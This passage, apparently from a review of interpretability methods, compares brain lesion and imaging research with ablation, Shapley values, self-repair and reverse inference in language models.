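Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation, since removing the units for either one lowers performance much more in that domain than in the other. Removing the social units also has a larger effect in their own domain, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The overall average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally would lower the average loss from 25.9 to 19.1 points.

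An example from one model shows the dissociation in ordinary text. This time, the researchers zeroed the top 5% of a domain's units and asked the model what happens to a rubber band left in a hot car. With its language units zeroed, the model described the physics correctly but made grammatical mistakes. When the researchers zeroed its physical-reasoning units instead, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

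This seems to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models could do nothing without their language units. But the two studies define language units differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted sentences with nonwords, which finds units that respond to any meaningful text. Han and colleagues compared pairs of meaningful texts, which in most of the language tasks differ in a single grammatical feature. Units needed for every sentence resemble unit C, so attribution patching misses them.

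### Why the localizer and attribution results differ

Jamaa and colleagues found no specialized units, while Han and colleagues found them in every model they tested. Four models appear in both studies (Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B), so the choice of models does not explain the different results.

The most likely reason is how the units were ranked. Jamaa and colleagues ranked units by the difference in their activity, so units like B could fill the list. Han and colleagues also required units to have an estimated effect on the answer. Guo and colleagues' work on sparse autoencoders supports this explanation, since features chosen by estimated effect influenced the output more than features chosen by correlation.

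The two studies also examined different units. Each value in a layer's output combines contributions from that layer and earlier ones, and all later layers can use it, so zeroing it may disturb many tasks at once. The units inside a feed-forward part are more numerous, and each may handle a narrower part of the computation. One study used ten stories per condition as stimuli, and the other used between 204 and 2,000 matched pairs per social task.

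Finally, the ablations differed in strength. Jamaa and colleagues set activations to zero, while Han and colleagues used replacement values that push the model towards the wrong answer. When they tried zeros instead in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss on other tasks in the same domain shrank to 8.5 points for language and 1.5 for social reasoning. An effect of 1.5 points would be easy to miss in a comparison of 11 models on unfamiliar tests.

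The results are compatible because a model can have units that matter mainly for one domain even if a contrast in activity fails to find them. Ranking the same units by both methods, with the same stimuli and ablation, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the ranking method alone.

### How closely the division resembles the brain's

Han and colleagues conclude that language models develop the same modular organization as the human brain. They add that saving energy cannot be the only reason for it, because training does not penalize a model for having many active units. The conclusion that the organization is the same depends on whether the units group by type of reasoning or by something simpler.

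Shared vocabulary could also explain why tasks in the same domain share units. Social tasks mention people and feelings, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template. Han and colleagues therefore also grouped the tasks by prompt similarity and scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. The grouping by shared units scored 0.78, and the best of four measures of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain still shared more units after the researchers took prompt similarity into account, but this effect was weakest with the measure that best captures the meaning of whole sentences, so a better measure might weaken it further.

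These controls also cover only the prompts, not the answers. Han and colleagues calculated attributions at the last position before the answer, where a unit that makes one number more likely than another could help with every arithmetic task. But similar answers cannot explain all the overlap, because the physical tasks overlap almost as much as the formal ones, even though their answers are as different as "floats" and "dissolves".

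As a control, the researchers also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from the other domains but hardly separated the kinds of reasoning from one another, even though the prompts were the same. The researchers infer that the finer division depends on being able to solve the problems. However, GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, which weakens the control. When the difference between versions hardly affects the output, attribution patching has little effect to measure, regardless of the role vocabulary plays in the larger models. A large model that responded to the difference but answered wrongly would be a better comparison.

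Several of the tasks are near duplicates, such as addition in digits and addition in words, or three versions of agreement between a determiner and its noun. Units shared among these are weak evidence of a common system for formal reasoning or language. Arithmetic and computer code share more units with each other than with physical reasoning, which is stronger evidence because arithmetic and code are written quite differently.

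The separation is also a matter of degree. Ablating the physical-reasoning units lowered performance in the other domains by 4.1 points, about a quarter of the loss in physical reasoning itself. When the researchers ablated the top 5% of units in Qwen2.5-32B instead of the top 0.1%, performance fell by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them. Some convergence is inevitable as the sets grow, but it means the clear division holds only for the most influential units. Attribution patching also misses units like C, which may be equally important to several domains, so the domains could share more units than these results show.

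The study contains no brain recordings. Han and colleagues assigned the tasks to brain networks based on earlier research, and they note that nobody has tested many of these tasks against brain responses. Units for all four domains also sit side by side in the same middle and late layers, rather than in separate areas as in the brain. A direct test would be to scan people doing the same 46 tasks and see whether the tasks that share units in the models also share brain areas.

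## What removing a component shows about its causal role

Localizers and attribution patching only identify candidate units. In both cases, researchers then ablated those units to find out whether they mattered. Brain researchers have long used lesions for the same purpose. But the effect of removing a part depends on how the remaining parts behave without it and, in an artificial neural network, on what the researcher puts in its place.

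### Lesions and stimulation in the brain

Much of the early map of the human brain came from single patients. The case of Victor Leborgne, known as "Tan", linked speech production to the inferior frontal lobe, and that of Henry Molaison (patient H.M.) linked memory to the hippocampus. Such studies declined from the 1980s, partly because of functional imaging. In *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023) argue for reviving them. Imaging has a "causality gap", because it can identify areas involved in a function without showing that the function depends on them. A lesion study can show that damaging an area is enough to impair a function, but not that the function fails only when that area is damaged. Amnesia, for example, can also follow lesions outside the hippocampus.

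A stroke tends to damage areas supplied by the same artery together, as Moore, Demeyere and colleagues point out in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (2023). A statistical map can therefore wrongly link a deficit to damage in tissue next to the critical area.

Surgeons can choose the site more precisely with electrical stimulation. While a patient performs a task during an operation, a brief current reversibly disables about 5 mm² of the brain's surface. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* (Alexandratou, Sefcikova and colleagues, 2025) combines 4,325 sites where stimulation changed behaviour, across 954 patients. However, surgeons choose the sites for medical reasons, and the map includes only sites with an effect, so it can't show how often stimulating the same place had none.

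Permanent and temporary lesions of the same brain area can have opposite effects. People with permanent damage to the frontal eye fields, which help control gaze, are worse at suppressing eye movements, but in one experiment, magnetic pulses that briefly disrupted this area made people better at it. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, suggest several reasons for such discrepancies, including that a damaged brain may reorganise before anyone tests it and that some techniques also disrupt nerve fibres passing through the area.

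Local damage can also disturb distant areas, even ones with no direct connection to the damaged site, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. A deficit may therefore result from a disturbance elsewhere. In the Sprague effect, first described in cats, a second lesion partly or completely restores a function that the first lesion impaired. One theory is that the two areas compete, so the first lesion leaves the other area with too much influence, and the second lesion removes that influence.

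### Two units that do the same job

Removing parts one at a time can fail even in a network with two units. Suppose that A and B both copy the input X, which is 0 or 1, and that the output Y is 1 if either unit is 1:

A = X

B = X

Y = A or B

When X = 1, setting units to zero has these results:

| Units removed | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
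| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two units can each produce the same output alone, a researcher who removed one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on the two of them. This is called overdetermination. Moore and colleagues describe the same problem in patients. If a deficit appears only after damage to two areas, every patient with damage to just one of them counts as evidence against the other.

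The Shapley value avoids this by testing components in all combinations. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly. Let n be the number of components and v(S) the network's performance when only the components in the set S are intact. The Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the components in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore what a component adds on average when a researcher builds up the network one component at a time, in every possible order. With two units there are two orders. A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is one half, and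 the same goes for B.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) explains that only this method meets four conditions at once:

- The values add up to the performance of the whole network.
- Interchangeable components receive equal values.
- A component that never adds anything receives zero.
- The values for two tasks combined are the sums of the values for each.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, because n components have 2ⁿ subsets. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 144 attention heads and so about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of heads. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a random sample of orderings. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) describes reducing the computation further by stopping each ordering once fewer than half of the heads remain. This changes the quantity being estimated, arguably for the better, because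 a language model without most of its heads barely functions, and removing one more may reveal little about the intact model.

### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and multiple lesions in a network small enough to trace by hand. An evolutionary algorithm had developed the network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It had 19 neurons, including 12 inputs and one output for each of six actions. It averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play.

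Silencing neuron 0, which removed all 11 of its connections, hardly affected the score. But cutting only the neuron's connection to itself did more harm than any other single lesion.

Neuron 0 was the output for "no action". An input, neuron −4, excited it, while its connection to itself inhibited it. Cutting the self-connection let neuron 0 overpower the other outputs, and the player froze. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 as well restored normal play. This is a Sprague effect, and it can't be due to reorganisation, because the network's connections were fixed.

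Fakhar and Hilgetag then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings. Neuron 0 now ranked first among the neurons, and its connection to itself first among the connections. The connection from neuron −4, which had seemed unremarkable in single lesions, received a negative value because it did harm whenever the restraint was missing.

The researchers conclude that single lesions give a biased picture of what each part contributes. This is convincing for the two connections, because their effects depend on each other. It is less clear for neuron 0. Silencing it removes both connections together, so their interaction does not explain why the neuron ranks first. The intact network also plays about as well without neuron 0. Single lesions would be more useful for finding out which parts this network could lose.

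Comparing the two measures did not reveal the problem either, because neither took account of what happens when several parts are missing. The single lesions that lowered the score most also tended to disturb the correlations among the neurons most, which seems to confirm the ranking.

The nearly silent unit described earlier comes from a later study, in which Fakhar and colleagues calculated each unit's Shapley value at every time step. At each step, the values add up to the network's output, so they split the output signal into one part per unit. These parts can differ from the units' recorded activity. In a simple example, the researchers added 30 waves together, and each wave's contribution was identical to the wave. The contributions changed shape when the researchers passed the total through a function that squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. In the trained network, similar processing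 accounts for the nearly silent unit's large contribution.

### Self-repair in language models

Ablating a component of a large language model often hurts performance less than the component's role would suggest. McGrath and colleagues documented this in 2023 in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They measured how ablating a layer changed the score of the model's preferred answer, both when all other layers kept their normal outputs (the direct effect) and when later layers could respond (the total effect). The total effect was usually smaller, although they had expected it to be at least as large because later layers would also lack the lost information. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the loss.

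Part of this compensation came from a later attention layer, which often contributed more than before. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues called the attention layers' larger contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined

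self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score directly, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair, the amount the rest of the model makes up, is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the score rose after an ablation.

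Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalization, the step in which a language model rescales its activations to a standard size before producing its output. Removing a head usually makes the total activation smaller, so normalization enlarges whatever remains. Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and normalization enlarges the rest by 2%. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of only 0.21, even though no other head or feed-forward layer has changed what it does.

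Backup heads are a clearer example of compensation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads are mainly responsible for producing the right name, "Mary", which normally leads the wrong one by 2.57. Removing all three reduced this lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensated. Removing the three heads together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

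Ablating a single head underestimates the main heads, because the backups compensate for their loss, and can miss the backups, because they do little while the main heads work. Gong and colleagues ablated each of the remaining heads twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew when the main heads were absent. This ranking identified the backups with a score of 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. However, the ranking method requires researchers to know the main heads in advance.

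### Whether anything switches on

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that compensate for an ablation were already active before it, although words such as "backup" and "repair" suggest that they take up new work. Suppose one component adds 4 to the score and another subtracts a quarter of whatever the first adds, so that together they contribute 3. Removing the first component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4. The second component follows the same rule before and after the ablation, even though the smaller drop looks like repair.

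To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of a signal instead of deleting it. They used models that judge whether statements are true or false. A strength of λ = 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal either way, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer, and found that many followed a straight line:

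contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the signal. A component with a negative γ opposes the signal, so it is called a counterweight. If a component switched on only after a loss, its contribution would instead stay level and then rise. Of the 81 later components tested across four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well.

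The study covers one task, and the researchers chose components whose parameters linked them to words for truth or falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. They also applied the test to ten heads in GPT-2 small that deal with names. The seven that followed the line were all counterweights. This result is compatible with the description of backups as dormant, although the two seem to conflict. A head with own = 1 and γ = −1 is already linked to the signal in the intact model but contributes nothing there, and it contributes 1 when the signal is gone.

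Parts of a model can also oppose each other in normal use. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added. This mechanism cannot explain all self-repair, because one of the two exceptions was GPT-2, where self-repair is especially well documented.

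The amount of repair also differs between models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested six Pythia models on similar sentences about names. In each model, they estimated the effect of removing heads that together contributed 0.5 to the right name's lead. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, slightly more than made up for the loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, the lead still fell by 0.38. One reason is that the heads that suppress the right name were much stronger in the smallest model, where they normally lowered the name's lead by 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the largest. Heads with equal direct contributions can therefore look dispensable in one model and important in another.

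*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) instead predicts from theory that redundancy grows as models become larger. Results from a single task can't settle whether it does, and redundancy may also differ between tasks. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed the main components that four models use to represent whether something is animate, then searched for replacements. They found no compact backup, though they note that the search could have missed one spread over many components.

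### Missed causes and broken chains

Most ablation studies rely on a counterfactual test, in which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) takes two long-standing objections to this test and applies them to neural networks.

Removing one component at a time misses redundant causes. Suppose that Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and without Billy's, so by this test neither counts as a cause. In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Backup heads resemble Billy's rock in this variant, because they take over only when other heads fail. Researchers can look for them by removing the components they already know about and searching again.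 When the causes act simultaneously, as in the A-or-B network, removing either one alone has no effect, so researchers have no known component to remove first.

Mueller recommends inserting activations as well as removing them. In the A-or-B network, setting A to 0 never changes the output, but setting A to 1 when X = 0 turns the output on. This reveals A's influence without testing combinations.

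The problem may be less severe in practice than in the example. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in networks usually add up, so each one has some measurable effect. But researchers often keep only components whose effects exceed a threshold, and redundant ones may fall below it. Mueller also argues that missing even a few components is not acceptable, because if some kinds of behaviour have more redundancy than others, the omissions will make the map systematically wrong about the more redundant kinds.

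The other objection is that causal links do not always combine into chains. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. Survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but survival did not depend on the boulder. A network can contain the same pattern:

B = A

Y = 5 + B − A

Suppose changing A changes B, and changing B alone changes the output, Y. If A also affects Y by another route, the two effects can cancel, so that changing A leaves Y the same. Researchers who have confirmed the links from A to B and from B to Y therefore cannot conclude that changing A changes Y.

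Requiring every component to affect the output can remove intermediate steps from the explanation. Mueller illustrates this with a feature that helps a small model continue numbered lists. An earlier study had found the feature, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself instead of on the model's answer, and found that features for particular numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which in turn fed features for increasing sequences. The search also returned features for citations, which may have more to do with the texts used than with counting.

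Even a clear effect of a single component can depend on the rest of the network. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the effect measured by activation patching includes interactions with other components. These interactions grow with the distance between the normal and substituted activations, but are negligible if the model is nearly linear between them.

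*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) draws the practical consequence that patching one head cannot, in general, show whether its effect would stay the same if another head changed. The remedy is to patch the other head too, both alone and together with the first. The interaction is then

effect of both − effect of A − effect of B

In the A-or-B network this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the two units acted independently, it would be zero.

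### What takes the place of a removed activation

A surgeon can take tissue out, but a unit in a network always has some value. Suppose that a unit's activation is 11 for true statements and 9 for false ones, and that the reference data contain equal numbers of both. For a true statement, the common methods substitute these values:

| Method | Replacement | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 |
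| Mean ablation | The average over a reference set | 10 |
| Resample ablation | The activation on a randomly chosen input | 11 or 9 |
| Counterfactual ablation | The activation on a matched input with a different answer | 9 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that harms performance least | Found by training |

Mean ablation sets the unit to its neutral value of 10, which removes the distinction between true and false. Zero ablation moves the unit ten times as far from neutral as a false statement would, in the same direction, so later components receive an extreme version of the signal for "false". Resample ablation leaves the unit unchanged about half the time and reverses the signal the other half. Ahmad and colleagues therefore call every ablation a dose, and object that the data, not the researcher, determine its size in zero, mean and resample ablation.

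Extreme values matter because training has adapted each component only to the activations that normally reach it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing an irrelevant component can give later, relevant components inputs they were not trained to handle. The model then fails, and the irrelevant component appears necessary. To preserve performance, the researchers had to keep more components when they zeroed the rest than when they replaced them with averages.

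Zero ablation can also err in the other direction, making a helpful component look harmful. Rushing and Nanda found a head that supported the correct word, yet removing it sometimes raised that word's score. The head was in the last layer, so only normalization could have caused the increase.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours mean and resample ablation because they keep activations closer to their usual range. Both methods remove only information that varies across the reference set. If that set contains only English sentences about names, ablation preserves whatever the component does for all such sentences. This helps to isolate a narrow task, but the result then depends partly on the choice of reference set.

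These methods can still create states that never normally occur. Mueller gives the example of two units whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which they never reach. Resampling only one unit would usually move the pair off the circle too. Resampling both together keeps them on it, but combines their activations from one sentence with the rest of the network's activations from another.

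Optimal ablation is meant to avoid harm caused by the replacement itself. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes starting from the average and adjusting it until the model's predictions are as good as possible. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares the result with the other replacements in the table. A component then counts as important only if no constant can stand in for it. This demanding standard may understate a component's importance if most test inputs share an answer that the chosen constant favours.

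Another precaution is to compare the ablation with an equally large but meaningless disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this in an image-recognition network, for example by flipping the signs of the changes the ablation makes. Any difference in the damage must then come from the content of the removed activations, not the size of the change. The usual comparison with random units does not guarantee this.

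### What a single ablation supports

Claims that a component "matters" can refer to three different properties. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when that component alone is replaced. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when all the other components under study are replaced. Its contribution is the amount it adds to performance, which the Shapley value averages over all combinations of the others. The A-or-B network and two variants show how far these can diverge when X = 1:

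| Network | Is A necessary? | Is A sufficient? | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A or B | No | Yes | ½ |
| Y = A and B | Yes | No | ½ |
| Y = A | Yes | Yes | 1 |

A has the same Shapley value in the first two networks, but the answers to the other questions are opposite. A Shapley value therefore cannot replace the separate tests, even when a researcher can calculate it exactly.

A single ablation tests only whether a component is necessary. Copying a component's activation from a successful run into a failed one comes closer to testing sufficiency, but it shows only that the component is enough given everything else in the failed run. In the arithmetic experiment described at the start, for instance, the model still had the numbers and a working output layer in the failed run.

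All of these properties also depend on the inputs. Mueller imagines one unit that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a model predict the names of countries. On texts that contain both kinds of term, it may be that neither unit is necessary. On texts with only geographical terms, the geographical unit may be necessary. A researcher who tested for necessity only on the mixed texts would miss both units.

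An ablation therefore shows how much a chosen measure of the output changes, on the inputs tested, when a component's activation is replaced with a particular value and later components can respond. A large change shows that the output depends on the component's activation in the otherwise intact network but, as with the language units, not that the component is used only for this task. If nothing changes, the network can work without whatever distinguishes the normal activation from the replacement, as long as its other parts are intact. The component may still have been producing the output before its removal.

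Removing each component in turn can still leave its function unknown. Fakhar and Hilgetag cite a study of a simulated microprocessor in which removing certain transistors stopped only particular video games from starting, although no transistor was specific to any game.

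## Inferring what function a component performs

Ablation and patching can show that a component affects the output. To infer what the component does, researchers often rely on what it has responded to before. They call a brain area that is active when people read a "language area", and a unit that is active on contracts a "legal unit". They then use these names to interpret new observations, for example by taking activity in the language area as a sign that somebody is using language.

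### Reverse inference

Brain imaging experiments normally support claims of the form "when people use process X, area Z is active". A reverse inference concludes from activity in Z that people are using X. Poldrack's *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) described an "epidemic" of this reasoning. In one of its examples, people could punish others who had cheated them in an economic game. Effective punishment activated the dorsal striatum, which other studies had linked to reward, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding.

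As a deduction, this fails. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street does not prove that it rained, because a pipe may have burst. Poldrack nevertheless considers reverse inference useful as evidence, and measures its strength with Bayes' rule:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / P(active)

Here P(process) is the prior, the probability that the task involves the process before anyone looks at the scan. P(active) is the overall probability of activity, with or without the process:

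P(active) = P(active | process) × P(process) + P(active | no process) × P(no process)

His worked example is the inference from activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, to language. He searched BrainMap, a database of published imaging results, for activity within a cube 20 mm wide in that area. These are the numbers of experimental comparisons he found:

| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
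| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. If language was as likely as not beforehand, its probability given the activity is

0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

The odds rise from 1 to about 2.3. The ratio of the new odds to the old is the Bayes factor, and by a common convention a value between 1 and 3 is weak evidence.

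A prior of 0.5 is also usually too high, because researchers mostly use reverse inference when the task was not designed to involve the process. With a prior of 0.1, the same activity raises the probability of language only to 0.20. In the database itself, 27% of all comparisons concerned language. The share rose to 45% among comparisons with activity in Broca's area, so even these were more likely to concern something other than language.

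### How selectivity changes the conclusion

The inference is weak because Broca's area responds to much else. As *Fronto-thalamic networks and the left ventral thalamic nuclei play a key role* notes, the area also takes part in processing actions and music, and in working memory. The Bayes factor depends on how much more often an area is active with the process than without it:

Bayes factor = P(active | process) / P(active | no process)

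Suppose that a process activates an area 80% of the time. What the activity reveals then depends on how often the area is active without that process:

| Active without the process | Bayes factor | Probability of the process, prior 0.5 | Probability of the process, prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 8% | 10 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 0.8% | 100 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

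The area in the first row responds reliably to the process, but it responds just as reliably to everything else, so we can't infer from its activity that the process is occurring.

Smaller regions tend to be more selective. When Poldrack shrank the cube from 20 to 4 mm, the Bayes factor rose to 4.5, and when he enlarged it to 40 mm, the factor fell to 1.7. One common definition of Broca's area covers about 20 cubic centimetres, between the volumes of the 20 mm and 40 mm cubes, so an inference from "Broca's area" as a whole is probably weaker than the one in his main example.

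Defenders of reverse inference reply that researchers rarely need to rule out every possible process. Florian Hutzler proposed calculating the probabilities for a particular task, where only a few processes are plausible. In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, Poldrack (2013) accepts the analysis but objects that researchers seldom use reverse inference this way. They tend to use it where they don't know what to expect, and they rarely have earlier data from very similar tasks.

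The philosopher Edouard Machery has another reply, which Calzavarini and Cevolani explain in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*. He would drop the prior and ask only which of the hypotheses under examination makes the activity more likely. Suppose two theories of silent reading differ on whether readers imagine the sound of each word. If an area is active in 60% of tasks that involve imagined sound and 10% of comparable tasks that do not, its activity during silent reading favours the theory that readers imagine the sound by six to one. It doesn't matter that the area also responds to pain, provided that neither theory involves pain. But this only compares the two theories, and both could be wrong.

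Calzavarini and Cevolani also distinguish between accepting a hypothesis because of a reverse inference and choosing it as the next one to test. Choosing a hypothesis to test requires much less evidence, and many researchers use reverse inference for this purpose.

### Measuring selectivity with large databases

Estimating selectivity requires results from many different tasks. NeuroSynth, an online platform, collects them automatically from more than 14,000 studies. It extracts the locations of activity that each article reports and the words that the article uses often. It treats frequent use of a word such as "pain" as a sign that the study involved pain. For any location, it can compare how often studies with and without the word report activity there.

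In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used NeuroSynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which many kinds of task activate, is selective for pain. They found that the region was more strongly linked with pain than with executive processes, conflict or salience, and they also compared pain with over 3,000 other terms. Tal Yarkoni, who created NeuroSynth, objected that they had ranked the terms by Z-scores. A Z-score measures the strength of the evidence for an association, so even a weak association can have a high Z-score if enough studies support it.

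Another difficulty was that NeuroSynth sets the prior for every term to 0.5, although pain appears in about 3.5% of the studies and memory in 16%. If activity in some area had a Bayes factor of 3 for each term, NeuroSynth would give both a probability of 75%. With their actual frequencies as priors, the probabilities would be about 10% for pain and 36% for memory. Even these frequencies reflect what researchers choose to study, which may differ from how often people feel pain or remember things outside a scanner.

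Researchers can also test reverse inferences on tasks that the database does not contain. Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, combined scans of 837 people from 30 studies covering 196 experimental conditions. They labelled each condition with terms such as "faces", "digits" or "left hand", then trained a decoder to predict the terms, leaving out three studies to test it on. They repeated this 100 times with different studies left out, and report that the decoder could identify the terms in new tasks.

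This is better evidence than a selective reading of the literature, but most of the terms describe what people saw, heard or did. Only a few, such as "calculation" and "language", come close to naming a mental process. Poldrack had already pointed out in 2006 that a database can only support inferences about the categories its makers used, which were much coarser than the processes in psychological theories.

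### Good markers that do not perform the function

Even perfect selectivity for a process would not show that a component performs it. Weiskopf's *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* separates predictive reverse inference, which needs only a reliable sign of a process, from functional reverse inference, which also requires that the activity carry out the process. Doctors use the level of haemoglobin A1C in the blood as a sign of diabetes, and such a marker can be reliable without causing the disease. Similarly, if one brain area performs a process and always activates a second area, both areas predict the process equally well, though only the first performs it.

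In an extreme case, a network unit with no outgoing connections is active only when the subject is plural. A reverse inference from its activity to a plural subject would never fail, even though the unit has no effect on the verb.

### Names for units and features

Researchers usually name a unit or feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. This can make it seem more selective than it is. Suppose a model reads 10,000 passages, of which 100 are legal, and a unit is active on 90% of the legal passages and 2% of the rest. It will be active on 90 legal passages and 198 others. If it responds most strongly to legal text, the top twenty passages may all be legal, and the name will look obvious. Yet when the unit is active on a new passage, there is only a 31% chance (90/288) that the passage is legal.

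Interpretability researchers can measure these rates more easily than brain researchers can, because they can run the model on as much text as they like. The rates still depend on the choice of text. The same unit would look far more selective in a collection of court judgments.

A name can also fit the examples but misidentify what the unit detects. For example, Heap and colleagues' latent supposedly represented authority but only detected the fragment "Stark". More passages of the same sort would not expose the error. A better test would use passages about authority without "Stark", and passages with "Stark" that are unrelated to authority. If the description were right, the latent would activate on the first set but not the second.

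Labels can also transfer poorly to new inputs. Most of Naganna and colleagues' arithmetic units did not keep the same label across formats. Munigety's features for names had less effect in reworded sentences, even though their labels still predicted when they were active. A researcher who explains a model's answer by pointing to an active "legal" feature therefore needs separate evidence that the label fits this input and that the feature affected this answer.

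### The microprocessor with "Donkey Kong transistors"

Interventions can identify components that matter to a behaviour without showing what function those components perform. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this approach on a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Atari video game system, and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They then removed each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start.

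Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. When removing a transistor stopped only one game, a researcher who knew nothing about computers might call it a "Donkey Kong transistor" or a "Space Invaders transistor".

These transistors are causes by the interventionist definition. The simulation is deterministic, the researchers changed only one part, and the game failed to start. But Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors aren't specific to any game and belong to circuits that perform simple operations, such as adding.

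Suppose researchers test three games, and only Donkey Kong subtracts numbers while starting up. Removing a transistor from the subtraction circuit will then stop Donkey Kong alone, and the researchers may call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". That name reflects only which games they tested, so it gives them no reason to expect that a fourth game that also subtracts will fail too. Describing the transistor as part of the subtraction circuit would let them predict that failure.

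Measuring selectivity was no more helpful. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. They knew that the five they examined had no direct role in setting that brightness, and they suggest that the relationship probably reflected different stages of the game.

Fakhar and Hilgetag read the study as evidence against removing parts one at a time, and recommend removing them in combinations. This would reveal redundant transistors, but transistors would still be labelled by the game they affect. A Shapley value, for example, would measure a transistor's average contribution to starting Donkey Kong, not its function within the processor. Jonas and Kording instead suggest changing the behaviour being tested. Removing transistors would be more informative if the processor performed the same mathematical operation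 at every step.

Some neuroscientists reject the comparison between chips and brains. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls it "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their responses, have far more redundancy than chips and rewire themselves as they learn. He argues that the brain's software is its hardware, whereas a chip can run any number of programs. Evolution has also made the brain highly specialised, so methods that fail on a chip might work on a brain.

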